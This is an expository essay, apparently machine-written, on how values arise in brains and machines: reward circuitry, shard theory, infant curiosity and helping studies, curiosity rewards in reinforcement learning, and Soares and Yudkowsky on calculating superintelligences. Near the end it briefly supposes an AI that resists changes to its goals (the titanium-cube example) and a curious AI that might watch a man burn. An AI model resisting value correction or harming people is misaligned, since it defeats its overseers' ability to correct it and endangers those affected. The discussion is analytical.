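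Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, add evidence from cell types. Recent atlases of the mouse brain classify neurons by their active genes. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety. Chen and Macosko argue that a general learner can grow by adding more cells of the same few types, whereas each innate drive or reflex needs specialized cell types of its own. They also note that the human cortex became twice the size of the chimpanzee's in about six million years, which is easier to explain if evolution mostly added more cells of existing types.

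The variety is well established, since several atlases show it, but Chen and Macosko's explanation is less secure. Their article is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and they thank Byrnes for the idea and for help with the writing, so it is not an independent endorsement of his theory. The deep regions also control breathing and swallowing, and swallowing alone involves dozens of muscles in a precise order. These regions might need many kinds of cell for such work even if they had little to do with reward. A small variety of cells in the cortex also doesn't prove that it starts without knowledge, because innate knowledge could lie in the connections.

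Stimulation experiments give more direct evidence about motivation. Activating particular groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itching or nausea. Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus and midbrain in human patients has produced despair, shame and, in one case, extreme generosity. These findings suggest that the deep regions deal with more than crude appetites. But the patients' cortex was working normally, as far as anyone knows, so it may have helped produce these feelings.

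The most common objection to Byrnes's theory is that it resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory from the 1960s and 70s in which evolution added a mammalian brain and then a rational one to a reptilian one. In fact, the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers. Byrnes agrees that the triune theory was rubbish, but says his own doesn't depend on it. He divides the brain by how its parts work rather than by their age, and thinks both subsystems are ancient. Even fruit flies seem to have something like them. The relative size of the two subsystems has changed, however. The telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the learning subsystem, makes up 22% of a frog's brain, 45% of a crocodile's and 87% of a human's.

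A more serious objection comes from psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides, who think evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. Other researchers think the cortex starts out rather like a neural network that evolution has already trained. Byrnes rejects these views mainly because he has spent years assuming that the cortex learns from scratch, and has kept finding satisfying explanations. This is some evidence for his view, but a flexible theory can also provide satisfying explanations when it is wrong. If his opponents are right, genes have more ways to influence what people value, and the next argument is much weaker.

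### Can genes make us afraid of death?

Most people are afraid of dying. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that evolution could not have given them this fear directly, even though it seems obvious why evolution would favor it.

Turner starts with an engineering problem. Suppose we want to build an AI that values trees. It will presumably learn a concept of a tree, but we can't know before training which parts of its network will hold that concept, so we can't write code that reads off its estimate of how many trees there are. According to Turner, the same problem applies to the genome. People learn the concept of death, probably in the cortex, which probably starts out random, so the cells that come to represent death will differ from person to person. The genome can hardwire a circuit only to cells whose position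 it can fix in advance, so it can't hardwire one that makes people afraid whenever they think about death.

By the same reasoning, Turner doubts that the genome can build circuits that detect whether you are thinking about your family, whether you think someone has higher status than you, or whether you think someone is scamming you. If Turner is right, the seven-year-old who was furious at her cousin for peeking had no inborn detector connected to her idea of cheating. But Turner does allow for inborn detectors that work directly on the senses. The cells that carry signals out of the eye are in predictable places, so genes could connect them to a circuit that responds to cute faces and releases reward.

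Turner thinks the brain probably has no circuit that locates the concept of a person by its position. Such a circuit might work if everyone's concepts ended up in about the same places, as they might if everyone learns edges first, then shapes, then people. But the brains of people born blind become organised very differently. A circuit that relied on the concept's position in sighted people would miss it in a blind person, who would then lose whatever concern for others depended on that circuit.

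This rules out one design, but there could be others. Genes could supply a rough template of a thing, and the brain could then look for the cells that respond most strongly to it. Turner concedes that evolution might find such a method. He first put the chance that the genome reaches several interesting mental events at 4%, raised it to 8% after talking to another researcher, then lowered it to 3%, partly after reading about Daniel Lehrman, who criticised theories of instinct in the 1950s. Lehrman argued that pecking in newly hatched chicks, a standard example of innate behaviour, develops from movements they make inside the egg, and that calling it innate only stops people from looking for the explanation.

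A commenter on Turner's post raised a better objection. Circuits for controlling the body evolved long before the cortex, and the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body. The thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon is enough to trigger the old fear response. So perhaps the genome doesn't need to locate the concept of danger, because the concept forms already linked to the body's reactions. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but said he knew of no evidence that the mechanism extends to abstract concepts.

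### Shards

If genes don't specify a fear of death or a love of friends, people must acquire them some other way. Quintin Pope and Turner's *shard theory* proposes one. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards. When a friend smiles at you, your brain's reward centre activates, and your brain strengthens whatever thoughts led up to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. You become more likely to have similar thoughts in similar situations, and with enough repetition this develops into a friendship shard.

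Pope and Turner give the example of a baby who likes juice. *Shard Theory – Is It True for Humans?* describes how she first learns to grab the pouch, then to move around looking for it, and then to work out where it might be. By then she has something like a value, because thinking of juice can influence a whole plan. Pope and Turner describe shards as bidding for plans, so a juice shard may have to compete with a shard for staying near her mother.

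The theory needs only simple innate rewards, which fits Turner's argument. It also explains why people can have values that seem inconsistent. Someone may be generous to friends and merciless at cards because different situations activate different shards. The theory is also consistent with the suggestion that pleasure trains us without becoming our aim, since a shard that formed because a friend's smiles were rewarding can be directed at the friend rather than the reward.

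Shard theory is less convincing about values that people acquire all at once. *Shard Theory – Is It True for Humans?* argues that the theory fits simple kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but neglects top-down influences, which may make values less tied to the situations in which people learned them. A girl who comes to believe that cheating at cards is wrong may apply this belief to a spelling test the next day, though nobody has ever rewarded her for not cheating on one. Pope and Turner can say that her brain generalises, but they need to explain why it generalises that far and no further. Behaviour geneticists object separately that many adult values are partly heritable.

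### From a flinch to the word "spider"

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that he knows of no good theory of how evolution encodes high-level desires. Marblestone thinks Byrnes has one. He uses a spider as an example to explain it in Patel's podcast interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*.

When a small, dark thing skitters towards you, a crude detector in the steering subsystem responds, and you flinch and receive a negative reward. The detector can recognise very little, but another part of the brain, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch from activity in the cortex a moment earlier. Byrnes calls such a predictor a *Thought Assessor*. It starts with connections from many cells in the cortex, keeps those that help it predict the flinch, and weakens the rest. The cells for "spider" are among those that help. They also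 become active when you read about spiders or when someone tells you there is one on your back, so the predictor responds then too, and the steering subsystem reacts as if it had detected something itself.

This would solve Turner's problem without the genome having to encode where any concept is located in the brain. The crude detector supplies examples, and ordinary learning finds the cells associated with them. This explanation supports Turner's claim that genes can't specify the concept of a spider, but it weakens the conclusion that they can have little to do with how we feel about spiders.

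Asterisk reports that Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of these predictors, each for a different innate reaction. One estimates how rewarding a thought is overall, much as V does, while others predict goosebumps, crying or running away. Having more than one helps when the body's needs change. Marblestone's list includes a predictor for being about to taste salt. If Robinson and Berridge's rats had one, the lever would have triggered it, and the steering subsystem could have immediately treated that prediction as rewarding when the body was short of salt.

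Some evidence suggests that brains can learn in this way. Young songbirds memorise an older bird's song and then practise it thousands of times. Some of their dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out closer to the memorised song than expected, so the reward depends on something the bird has learned. This correction stops when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the brain area where the flies learn. This looks more like many training signals than one.

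In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman used a computer model to show how a crude cue can lead to a better concept. Their model started with a detector for one thing making another move. The thing causing the movement is often a hand, so the detector could label examples of hands, from which the model learned to recognise them. With a face detector added, the model could then learn to tell where people were looking, because people tend to look at what their hands are doing.

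None of this shows that human brains contain Thought Assessors. Marblestone calls the theory "very speculative" in the interview, and writes in his essay that its details are far from validated. The theory also works better for some ideas, such as spiders, than for others, such as death. Spiders do sometimes run at people, which gives the predictor something to learn from, but a child has no experience of dying. The predictor would have to learn a fear of death from things that accompany it in the child's experience, perhaps pain or the loss of a grandparent, and it might learn to respond to hospitals instead. Byrnes's account of shame and affection, which requires innate detectors for social situations, is even more speculative.

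AI researchers have made great progress on network structure and learning rules, but they tend to train networks on mathematically simple targets, such as predicting the next word. Marblestone suspects that brains learn so well from so little experience because evolution shaped their targets extensively, giving different parts of the brain different ones and switching them on at different ages. Survival and having children could not themselves be the rewards, because they come too late to teach an animal anything. Instead, evolution built in rewards for things that tend to lead to them, such as warmth, play and exploration. If he is right, people have many more innate drives than the desire for happiness that Locke described, and more even than Hume listed.

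### One reward function, many adults

Even a complete list of innate rewards would not tell us what someone will value at forty. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, an article criticising shard theory, guessed that describing our innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. The extra detail has to come from something other than the circuitry. According to *Shard Theory*, an overview of Pope and Turner's ideas, a person's values depend on both their reward circuitry and their experience.

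Under the temporal-difference rule, two people with identical reward functions can learn opposite preferences because of a single experience. Suppose two sisters try olives. For both of them, the first olive tastes horrible and gives a reward of −1, but every later one would give +1. With α at 0.5, the first olive leaves each girl with a value of −0.5. The first sister refuses olives from then on, since not eating them is worth 0, and she never finds out that she would have liked them. The second has to eat another at her grandmother's house, which raises her value by half of 1 + 0.5, to 0.25, and she keeps eating olives from then on.

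The same reward can also produce different values. When a friend smiles at your joke, your brain might strengthen your affection for the friend, your taste for making people laugh, or your habit of saying whatever people want to hear, since all three led to the smile. Which one grows depends on what you were thinking at the time and on what happens with other people later. The reward function doesn't specify either of these.

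Some parents tell their children that an ice-cream van plays its jingle when it has run out of ice cream. A child who believes this may never ask for one, so the jingle's value to her stays at 0, however much she likes sugar. That value depends on what her parents told her and on her willingness to believe them. We can use a theory of reward to explain afterwards why she ignores the van and why the child next door runs after it. To predict how each child will respond, we would need to know what she has experienced and whom she listens to.

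## Curiosity, and whether calculation could replace it

Someone who gives up olives after one bad taste never finds out whether she would have come to like them. Any learner that sticks to what has worked so far will miss things like this, so it needs something to make it try what it doesn't yet value. In people, curiosity seems to do this. Psychologists have found signs of it in babies too young to have been taught it, and programmers have written it into reward functions. But some AI researchers think that a sufficiently intelligent mind could do without curiosity and work out what is worth knowing.

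### Toys behind boxes

Babies can't say what interests them, so psychologists time how long they look. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed animated displays to 42 infants of seven and eight months. In each display, a patterned box repeatedly rose and fell, revealing either a toy or an empty space. The toy was always there the first time. After that, it appeared every time in some displays, never in others, and at random in the rest, with a probability the researchers set. Each display ran until the baby looked away for a full second.

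The researchers measured how surprising each event was by imagining an ideal observer who starts with no idea how often the toy appears and learns by counting. If the toy has appeared k times in n reveals, this observer puts the chance of seeing it next time at (k + 1)/(n + 2). The surprise of an event, in bits, is −log₂ of its chance, so an event with a chance of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit and one with a chance of 1/4 has a surprise of 2 bits. After ten toys in ten reveals, another toy has a chance of 11/12 and a surprise of 0.13 bits, while an empty space has a chance of 1/12 and a surprise of 3.6 bits.

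The babies were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising. They were most likely to keep watching when an event had about a 42% chance of happening, or about 1.25 bits of surprise.

In this experiment, each standard-deviation increase in squared surprise made a baby only about 5% more likely to look away, and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The analysis also didn't account for differences between individual babies. In a second, more convincing experiment, thirty infants watched toys pop out of three boxes. The same increase made them about 43% more likely to look away, in a model that also accounted for which toy had appeared just before. According to *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience*, researchers have found similar preferences for moderate complexity in older children and adults.

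### A ball that rolls through a wall

Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, tested whether surprise makes babies do more than look. They showed 110 infants aged 11 months either an event that seemed impossible or a nearly identical ordinary one. In one version, a ball rolled down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a solid wall. When the experimenter lifted the screen, the ball was either resting against the wall or on the far side, as if it had passed through.

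The babies then got the ball and a new toy to play with. Those who had seen the ordinary event mostly played with the new toy, while those who had seen the impossible one mostly played with the ball and learned new things about it more readily. Many of them banged it on their trays, while babies who had seen a toy apparently floating in the air tended to drop that toy. Stahl told PBS that about 70% of the babies who saw the ball "pass through" the wall investigated it further, and that fewer than a fifth of the others tested whether it was solid. The two figures may not measure quite the same behavior.

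In *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, Perez and Feigenson (2022) repeated the wall experiment with 46 infants, who had 30 seconds with both toys. The infants explored the familiar toy an average of 3.76 seconds longer than the new one after the impossible event, while the difference was 0.09 seconds after the ordinary event.

Perez and Feigenson showed the impossible event to 20 more babies, then turned the wall around to reveal a large hole in it. These babies explored the familiar toy for 1.62 seconds less than the new one. In another group of 20, the difference was again close to zero, though the contrast with babies who got no explanation was only marginally significant. Across both groups, the babies who looked longest at the hole preferred the new toy most strongly.

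Seeing the hole probably calmed the babies down because they had wanted to know how the ball got through, and the hole showed them. If surprise had merely excited them, seeing the hole should not have calmed them. Distraction also seems unlikely, because they looked at the wall for about as long as babies who saw a solid one.

These babies sought out something very surprising, whereas the babies in the first study turned away from the most surprising events. This may be because a ball can't really pass through a wall, so there is a trick to discover, while a toy that comes and goes at random gives a baby nothing to work out. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* points out that children who attended only to the most surprising things could get stuck on something unlearnable, such as the pattern of raindrops.

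### Untaught, but perhaps not unlearned

Nobody teaches seven-month-olds to watch boxes, so their interest in them is unlikely to be a cultural value, but it could still be a learned one. By seven months, and certainly by eleven, babies have had many chances to discover that strange objects often rattle or light up, and that a parent smiles when they pick one up. They might have come to value surprises as a child comes to value an ice-cream van's jingle. According to The Independent, Stahl and Feigenson believed that younger infants would behave the same way as those in their study, but they hadn't tested any.

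Babies might learn from experience that walls stop balls and still have an innate urge to investigate when a wall doesn't stop one. Perez and Feigenson cite a 1992 experiment in which infants of two and a half months already looked longer at a ball on the wrong side of a wall. Infants that young have had much less time to learn, though looking is not the same as exploring. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* notes that researchers also disagree about how much of this looking is a response to unusual visual features of the scene.

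The banging may also have a simpler explanation. According to *Telling Apart Motor Noise and Exploratory Behavior, in Early Development*, an unexpected change may just make babies do more of everything, as it makes rats move more randomly. They would bang, finger and mouth the object, then gradually keep the actions they learned something from. In that case, babies would be born with a tendency to fidget when surprised, and would learn to investigate. That tendency would still be useful, but it is much cruder than wanting an explanation.

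Animals provide some indirect evidence that humans are born curious. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, cites experiments in which bumblebees rolled small balls around without any reward. He also describes *Portia*, a spider with about 100,000 neurons that stalks other spiders by roundabout routes and inspects the scene for longer if it finds an unexpected number of prey. Evolution can apparently build something like curiosity into a tiny brain, which makes it more plausible that humans are born with it too.

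### Curiosity as a reward

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb down ladders, jump over a skull and reach a key before scoring any points. A program that presses buttons at random almost never gets that far, so its reward stays at zero, and under the temporal-difference rule its values do too. Programmers can address this with *intrinsic motivation*, which in machine learning means a reward computed from the program's own experience rather than from success at the game.

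The simplest version rewards the program for being wrong about what will happen next:

r = |s' − f(s, a)|

Here s is the present situation, a is the program's action, f(s, a) is its forecast of the next situation, and s' is what actually happens. The reward is the size of the *prediction error*. (This error is about the world, whereas the error in the temporal-difference rule is about future reward.) As the program learns to predict what a door does, opening the door brings less and less reward, and the program has more to gain by trying something else.

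Pathak and colleagues used a reward of this kind in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). Their program got through about 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* without any reward from the game.

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda and colleagues rewarded a game-playing program for reaching unfamiliar screens. To measure how new a screen was, they trained one neural network to predict the output of another, whose random connections never changed. The output means nothing, but the trained network predicts it well only for screens like those it has already seen, so a larger error indicates a newer screen. With this reward, the program beat the average human score at *Montezuma's Revenge* without studying human play or reading the game's internal data.

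### The noisy television

A well-known flaw of rewarding prediction error is that a program can keep earning reward from random events it can't learn to predict. Suppose a room contains a drawer with a tricky catch and a television that shows a black or white screen at random. If black is 0 and white is 1, the best forecast for the television is always 0.5, and it is always wrong by 0.5. Suppose the error for the drawer starts at 1 and halves each time the program tries it.

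| Try | Drawer: error | Drawer: fall in error | Television: error | Television: fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 |

By the third try, the television gives twice as much reward as the drawer, and it will keep giving that reward forever. A program rewarded only for surprise will therefore keep watching it. In another study from 2018, Burda, Pathak and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze, and the program took far longer to learn to reach the goal.

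Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who pioneered artificial curiosity, had proposed a remedy in the early 1990s. He suggested rewarding *learning progress*, which the table shows as the fall in error:

r = error before learning − error after learning

The program now earns a reward from the drawer for as long as its predictions about the drawer keep improving. It earns nothing from the television, because it already forecasts 0.5 and can't improve on that. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner tried a similar reward in 2007 on a robot dog placed on a baby's play mat. The dog moved on to harder activities as it stopped learning from the easier ones.

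Learning progress would also explain the babies' preference for moderately surprising events. They have nothing left to learn about a toy that always appears, and a very improbable event may be a sign that the sequence can't be learned. But Kidd and colleagues allow for other explanations. Very surprising events may take too much effort to remember, or moderate surprise may produce the most comfortable level of arousal.

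Another way to deal with the television is to hide it from the part of the program that computes the reward. In the method Belikov describes, which Pathak and colleagues used in 2017, a network learns to guess which action the program has just taken from the scenes before and after. The network needs to represent only the things that the program's actions affect, so it tends to ignore such things as leaves blowing in the wind. The program then gets its curiosity reward only for errors in predicting the things the network represents. But if the program holds the television's remote control, its actions do change the screen, and the problem may come back.

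### Stuck on a toy

Belikov, of the SingularityNET Foundation, thinks that every reward of this general kind can trap a machine. One variant rewards *information gain*, or how much an observation tells the machine about the current state of the world. Each throw of a die reveals which of six equally likely faces came up, so it earns the machine log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The machine could keep throwing the die forever without learning anything that lasts.

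Another variant, *empowerment*, rewards a machine for being in situations where its actions make a large and predictable difference. If it can move in four directions and each leads somewhere different, it has 2 bits of empowerment. But a switch with 100 settings offers more than 6 bits, so the machine may keep flipping it. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and compares it to being hooked on computer games.

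He doubts that a better formula will solve the problem. Even addicted gamers eventually have to stop and eat, so he proposes giving machines a similar constraint. In his planned experiment, simulated predators lose energy whenever they move, and low energy makes their movements weaker and more erratic. A predator rewarded for empowerment would then have a reason to hunt, even without a reward for eating, because hunger reduces its control. Eating would be an instrumental goal, whereas Keramati and Gutkin made bodily need the source of reward.

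Belikov has proposed this experiment but has not yet reported results. Curiosity rewards have helped programs learn particular games, and combining several may offset some of their faults. But Belikov warns that a machine can exhaust or exploit any fixed curiosity reward, and that his own combinations don't guarantee endless discovery.

### A patch of odd-looking dirt

All these methods make discovery rewarding in itself. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky think a very intelligent machine wouldn't need that. They argue this in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They are replying to the claim that a superintelligent AI must be curious to learn, and will therefore share at least one thing that humans care about.

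They agree that the machine must investigate things, but it could decide what to investigate by estimating the *value of information*, which is how much better it expects to do by finding something out. In their example, a curious person might dig in an odd-looking patch of dirt just to see what's there, and find buried treasure. A mind without curiosity could also dig there because it has calculated that digging is worth the trouble.

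Suppose digging takes effort worth 1 unit and treasure is worth 100. With a 2% chance of treasure, digging yields 0.02 × 100 = 2 on average, for a net gain of 1. With a 0.5% chance, it yields only 0.5, for a net loss of 0.5. The mind should therefore dig only when the chance of treasure is above 1%.

In this example, digging both reveals whether there is treasure and retrieves it. To measure the value of the information alone, suppose the mind had a metal detector that is never wrong. The mind would then dig only when there was treasure to find.

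| Chance of treasure | Best result without detector | Result with detector | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 (walk on) | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 1% | 0 (either) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 1 (dig) | 1.98 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 49 (dig) | 49.5 | 0.5 |

The detector is most valuable when the mind is least sure whether to dig, and has no value if the mind already knows what is there. Babies also prefer events that are neither too predictable nor too surprising, but the detector's calculated value depends on the stakes as well as on uncertainty. A mind that used this calculation to decide what to investigate would never get stuck watching the noisy television, because no decision depends on whether the next screen is black or white.

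People might object that the benefits of following a hunch are often impossible to estimate. Soares and Yudkowsky reply that people think hunches are worth following only because they have proved useful before. A mind could study those cases and form a general idea of information that proves useful for unforeseen reasons. It might then adopt a policy of always investigating strange squawks from the bathroom, but checking discoloured ground only when that takes little effort.

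Such a policy could look just like curiosity. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares separates three things that people tend to confuse: the behaviour that helps us find things out, the drive that evolution used to produce it, and the enjoyment of discovery, which we value for its own sake. He accepts that an AI will need the behaviour, but says this doesn't mean it will value discovery. An AI with only the behaviour would be like the girl who plays fair only so that her cousins keep inviting her.

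Soares and Yudkowsky illustrate this with an AI whose goal is to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible kind. Once it no longer expected to find a better one, it would eat the best kind over and over until the end of time without getting bored.

They also point out that human curiosity is far from ideal. People long enjoyed stories about Thor throwing lightning bolts, while many students find the mathematics of lightning dull, even though it is much more useful. A calculating mind could direct its attention better. They argue that such a mind would see a pill that made it feel curious as no less pointless than a pill that made you enjoy opening car doors. You open car doors to get somewhere, and enjoying it might only slow you down.

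They think calculation is the most likely method for a superintelligence, but they don't claim that every AI will work like this. Language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, and other minds may investigate in ways that resemble neither curiosity nor calculation.

### Where the 2% comes from

Someone who has dug up 1,000 odd-looking patches of ground and found treasure under 20 of them can reasonably estimate a 2% chance of finding it under the next. A newborn has no such record, and doesn't know what dirt or treasure is. A commenter on Soares's post raised this problem, saying that a superintelligence might plan its way into curious behaviour, "but how do you get there?"

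A beginner that relies on calculation can also get stuck, like the sister who refuses olives. If it starts out believing the chance is 0.5%, it will never dig, so it will never discover that the chance is really 2%.

A better calculation would take the future into account. Suppose a beginner expects to come across 10,000 odd patches. It thinks there is a 20% chance that 2% of them hold treasure and an 80% chance that none do. A single dig has a 0.4% chance of success and an average loss of 0.6, so it looks like a mistake. But the beginner could dig up 200 patches as a test, with an expected total loss of 120. If the patches do hold treasure, it has a 98% chance of finding some during the test, and can then expect to gain about 9,800 from the rest. Allowing for the 80% chance that there is nothing to find, it should expect to gain about 1,800 overall.

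So the calculation can produce something very like childhood curiosity, provided the beginner has a long future in which to use what it learns. Another commenter on Soares's post makes this point about animals and notes that the young are much more curious than the old.

But the beginner still needs all those numbers before its first dig. If it started with rough beliefs about how often strange things turn out to matter, it could manage without a drive to explore, but those beliefs would be unlearned. It must also value treasure, because otherwise even certainty of finding it wouldn't justify digging. Calculation could therefore replace curiosity, but only in a mind that already wants something else. Soares and Yudkowsky assume the mind already wants something, since they are describing minds that have goals.

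Byrnes thinks a machine may need curiosity at first and could lose it later. He argues that a reinforcement learner can hardly get started in a complicated world without a drive like curiosity, so he expects programmers to include one. Once the machine can reflect on its own thinking, it could notice when it was investigating too little and correct this. He compares this to chess programs, which learn to protect their queens without any built-in attachment to them. Programmers could then let the curiosity fade to zero. People sometimes manage without curiosity too, as when a student who wants to be a doctor works through a textbook that bores her.

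Byrnes's suggestion is more convincing than saying that a learner never needs curiosity or always will. Programmers often make game-playing programs explore less as training goes on, so the tendency to explore can be temporary. But those programs then mostly repeat what has worked. They don't reason about what else might be worth knowing, and that part of the suggestion needs testing.

Machines may also have other ways past the beginner's problem. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy a grown cat's skills into its brain, but programmers can copy a trained network into as many robot cats as they like. If thousands of robots share their experience, even random exploration may be enough. Each robot could keep acting on a single theory until it succeeded or failed, and all the others could learn from the result, so the group would learn a great deal even though no single robot was curious.

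A machine can also learn from human explorers. Pretraining could give a language model a fair idea of how often something is buried under odd patches of ground, because people have dug them up and written about it. The model's estimate would depend partly on those people's curiosity, and it would have less evidence about places where nobody had dug.

### Would a curious machine stay curious?

Soares and Yudkowsky suspect that an AI that started out curious might replace its curiosity with calculation, to avoid wasting time on useless puzzles. This seems to conflict with their argument that an AI that wanted only to make titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wanted happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake should refuse to become one that investigates only when it expects the results to be useful.

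They answer that having a drive is different from approving of it. Someone who can't stop checking the news may be glad to lose the urge, whereas most people who love finding things out would not want to stop. An AI might regard its curiosity either way. Timing could matter too, if the drive has trained a lasting value before programmers turn it down. Someone whose childhood curiosity about numbers has grown into a love of mathematics might keep that love after the curiosity is gone.

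Some people hope that a powerful AI will stay curious, because it might then keep humans around to study. Soares doubts it would, because there are more efficient ways to satisfy curiosity. Byrnes thinks curiosity could make an AI more dangerous. A curious AI that found a man in a burning house might want to save him, but it might also want to see what he would do.

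## Social drives and learning values from other people

Curiosity alone would give a child no reason to want a man in a burning house to get out. She might want it because his fear upsets her, or because her mother would be ashamed of her if she just watched. Either way, other people have to matter to her, and psychologists disagree about how much of that she has to learn.

Locke thought that innate moral principles, if there were any, should be clearest in the people least affected by upbringing. Babies who can't yet talk are about as unaffected by it as people can be.

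### Helpers and hinderers

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), J. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom put on a puppet show for babies aged six and ten months. A wooden climber with large eyes tried twice to get up a steep hill and slid back. On its third try, either a "helper" came up from below and pushed it to the top, or a "hinderer" came down and pushed it to the bottom. The babies watched the two scenes in turn until their looking time had fallen by half. Then an experimenter, who didn't know which puppet had done what, held out both and waited for the baby to reach for one.

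All 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper, as did 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds. If babies reached at random, all 12 would pick the helper about one time in 4,000. Other babies saw the same puppets push an object that had no eyes and never moved by itself, and these babies showed no preference. In another experiment, babies preferred a helper to a neutral puppet, and a neutral puppet to a hinderer. This looked like good evidence for Hutcheson's moral sense, since the babies had nothing to gain from the climber's success.

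Damian Scarf and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in 2012. The climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, and babies may just like bouncing. When Scarf's team made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, after the hinderer had pushed it down, most babies chose the hinderer. When it bounced in both places, they showed no clear preference. The babies may have come to like whichever puppet appeared just before the bouncing because they associated it with something they enjoyed.

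Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes had rolled about in Scarf's version, so the babies couldn't tell that it wanted to go up. She left out the bouncing, fixed the climber's eyes on the hilltop, and found the preference again. That was a fair answer to Scarf, but other laboratories were having trouble finding any preference. Salvadori and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments with a show in which one puppet helps to open a box and another slams it shut, and found no preference in either.

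Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took unusual care to match Hamlin's procedure. They used animated hill films that Hamlin and her colleague Brandon Woo had made, sent Hamlin recordings of their practice sessions, and began only when she agreed that their method was close enough to hers. Of the 32 infants, 16 chose the helper and 20 chose the yellow triangle, which was the helper for some infants and the hinderer for others.

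The infants may not have seen the films often enough, since their looking time fell by only 22%. But those whose looking time fell further were no more likely to choose the helper. Woo and Hamlin had earlier shown the same films to 32 infants, and 23 chose the helper. Across the two studies, 39 of 64 infants chose the helper. If infants chose at random, at least that many would choose the helper about one time in twenty.

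Kelsey Lucca and colleagues then ran the largest test, in 37 laboratories on five continents. Their final analysis covered 567 infants between about five and ten months old. About 49% of those who saw the climber chose the helper. Of those who saw the puppets push a lifeless object, about 56% chose the puppet that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from half.

The newest study, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026), suggests the opposite. Babies watched a film over a video call in which a toy bear dropped its ball, and either one rabbit rolled it back or another ran off with it. After the babies had seen each version four times, the two rabbits appeared side by side for 30 seconds. Of 24 babies, 22 looked longer at the helper, and the average looking time was 10.1 seconds for the helper and 6.6 seconds for the other rabbit.

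The preference was less clear in a second experiment, in which one rabbit behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once. Only 27 of 48 babies looked longer at the rabbit that had been more helpful overall, and different analyses gave conflicting results about whether there was a preference. When the inconsistent act came first, the researchers found no preference.

Looking is also harder to interpret than reaching. Babies look longer at a ball that seems to have passed through a wall, so longer looking doesn't necessarily show approval. Hamlin also took part in this study, and Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian, who pooled 26 studies in 2018, found that her group tends to get larger effects than others do. They found an overall preference for helpful characters but warned that failed studies often go unpublished. Woo and colleagues report that the pooled preference holds even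 when failed studies are counted.

Later evidence does not support the claim that nearly every baby reaches for the helper. Some babies probably do prefer helpful characters by the end of their first year, at least in the ball show, but the preference is weaker or appears later than the first study suggested. By that age, people have also spent months helping them, for example by handing back things they dropped, so they could have learned to like helpers. Hamlin and Wynn have reported that three-month-olds look longer at the helper in the ball show, which would be harder to explain by learning if other laboratories found it too. Even then, babies might prefer the helper only because it could be useful to them.

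### Copying

If babies don't start with moral opinions, they must get them later, mostly from other people. The simplest way would be to copy those people. A built-in tendency to copy is also the main possible exception to the argument that something must already matter to a child before culture can teach her values.

In a 1965 experiment, Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, showed nursery-school children a film of a man attacking an inflatable doll in unusual ways. In one version, another adult then gave the man sweets and praise. In a second, the adult scolded and smacked him, and in a third, nothing happened to him. Left alone with the doll, the children who had seen him punished copied him least. Bandura's team then offered the children stickers and juice for every action they could reproduce, and the differences between the groups disappeared.

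So the children had all learned how to attack the doll by copying, but copying alone did not give them a reason to do it. Whether they did it depended on what they expected to happen afterwards, and on whether they liked sweets and disliked smacks.

Children also copy actions that have no apparent use, which psychologists call *over-imitation*. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and young children how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstration included poking a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing. When the box was transparent and the poking was visibly useless, the chimpanzees mostly skipped it, but the children still did it. Derek Lyons and colleagues (2007) found that children kept performing such steps even after being told to leave out anything silly.

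One explanation is that children assume an adult's deliberate actions must do something. This is sensible, since they can't see how many everyday devices, such as microwaves and door locks, work, and it requires only that they trust the adult. Another is that they want to be like the adult or to please her. To test this, Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank (2011) had one adult include useless steps when opening a box and a second adult leave them out. Children copied the useless steps more often when the first adult stayed in the room than when the second did. This difference is hard to explain if they thought the steps opened the box, since the box worked the same way whoever was watching.

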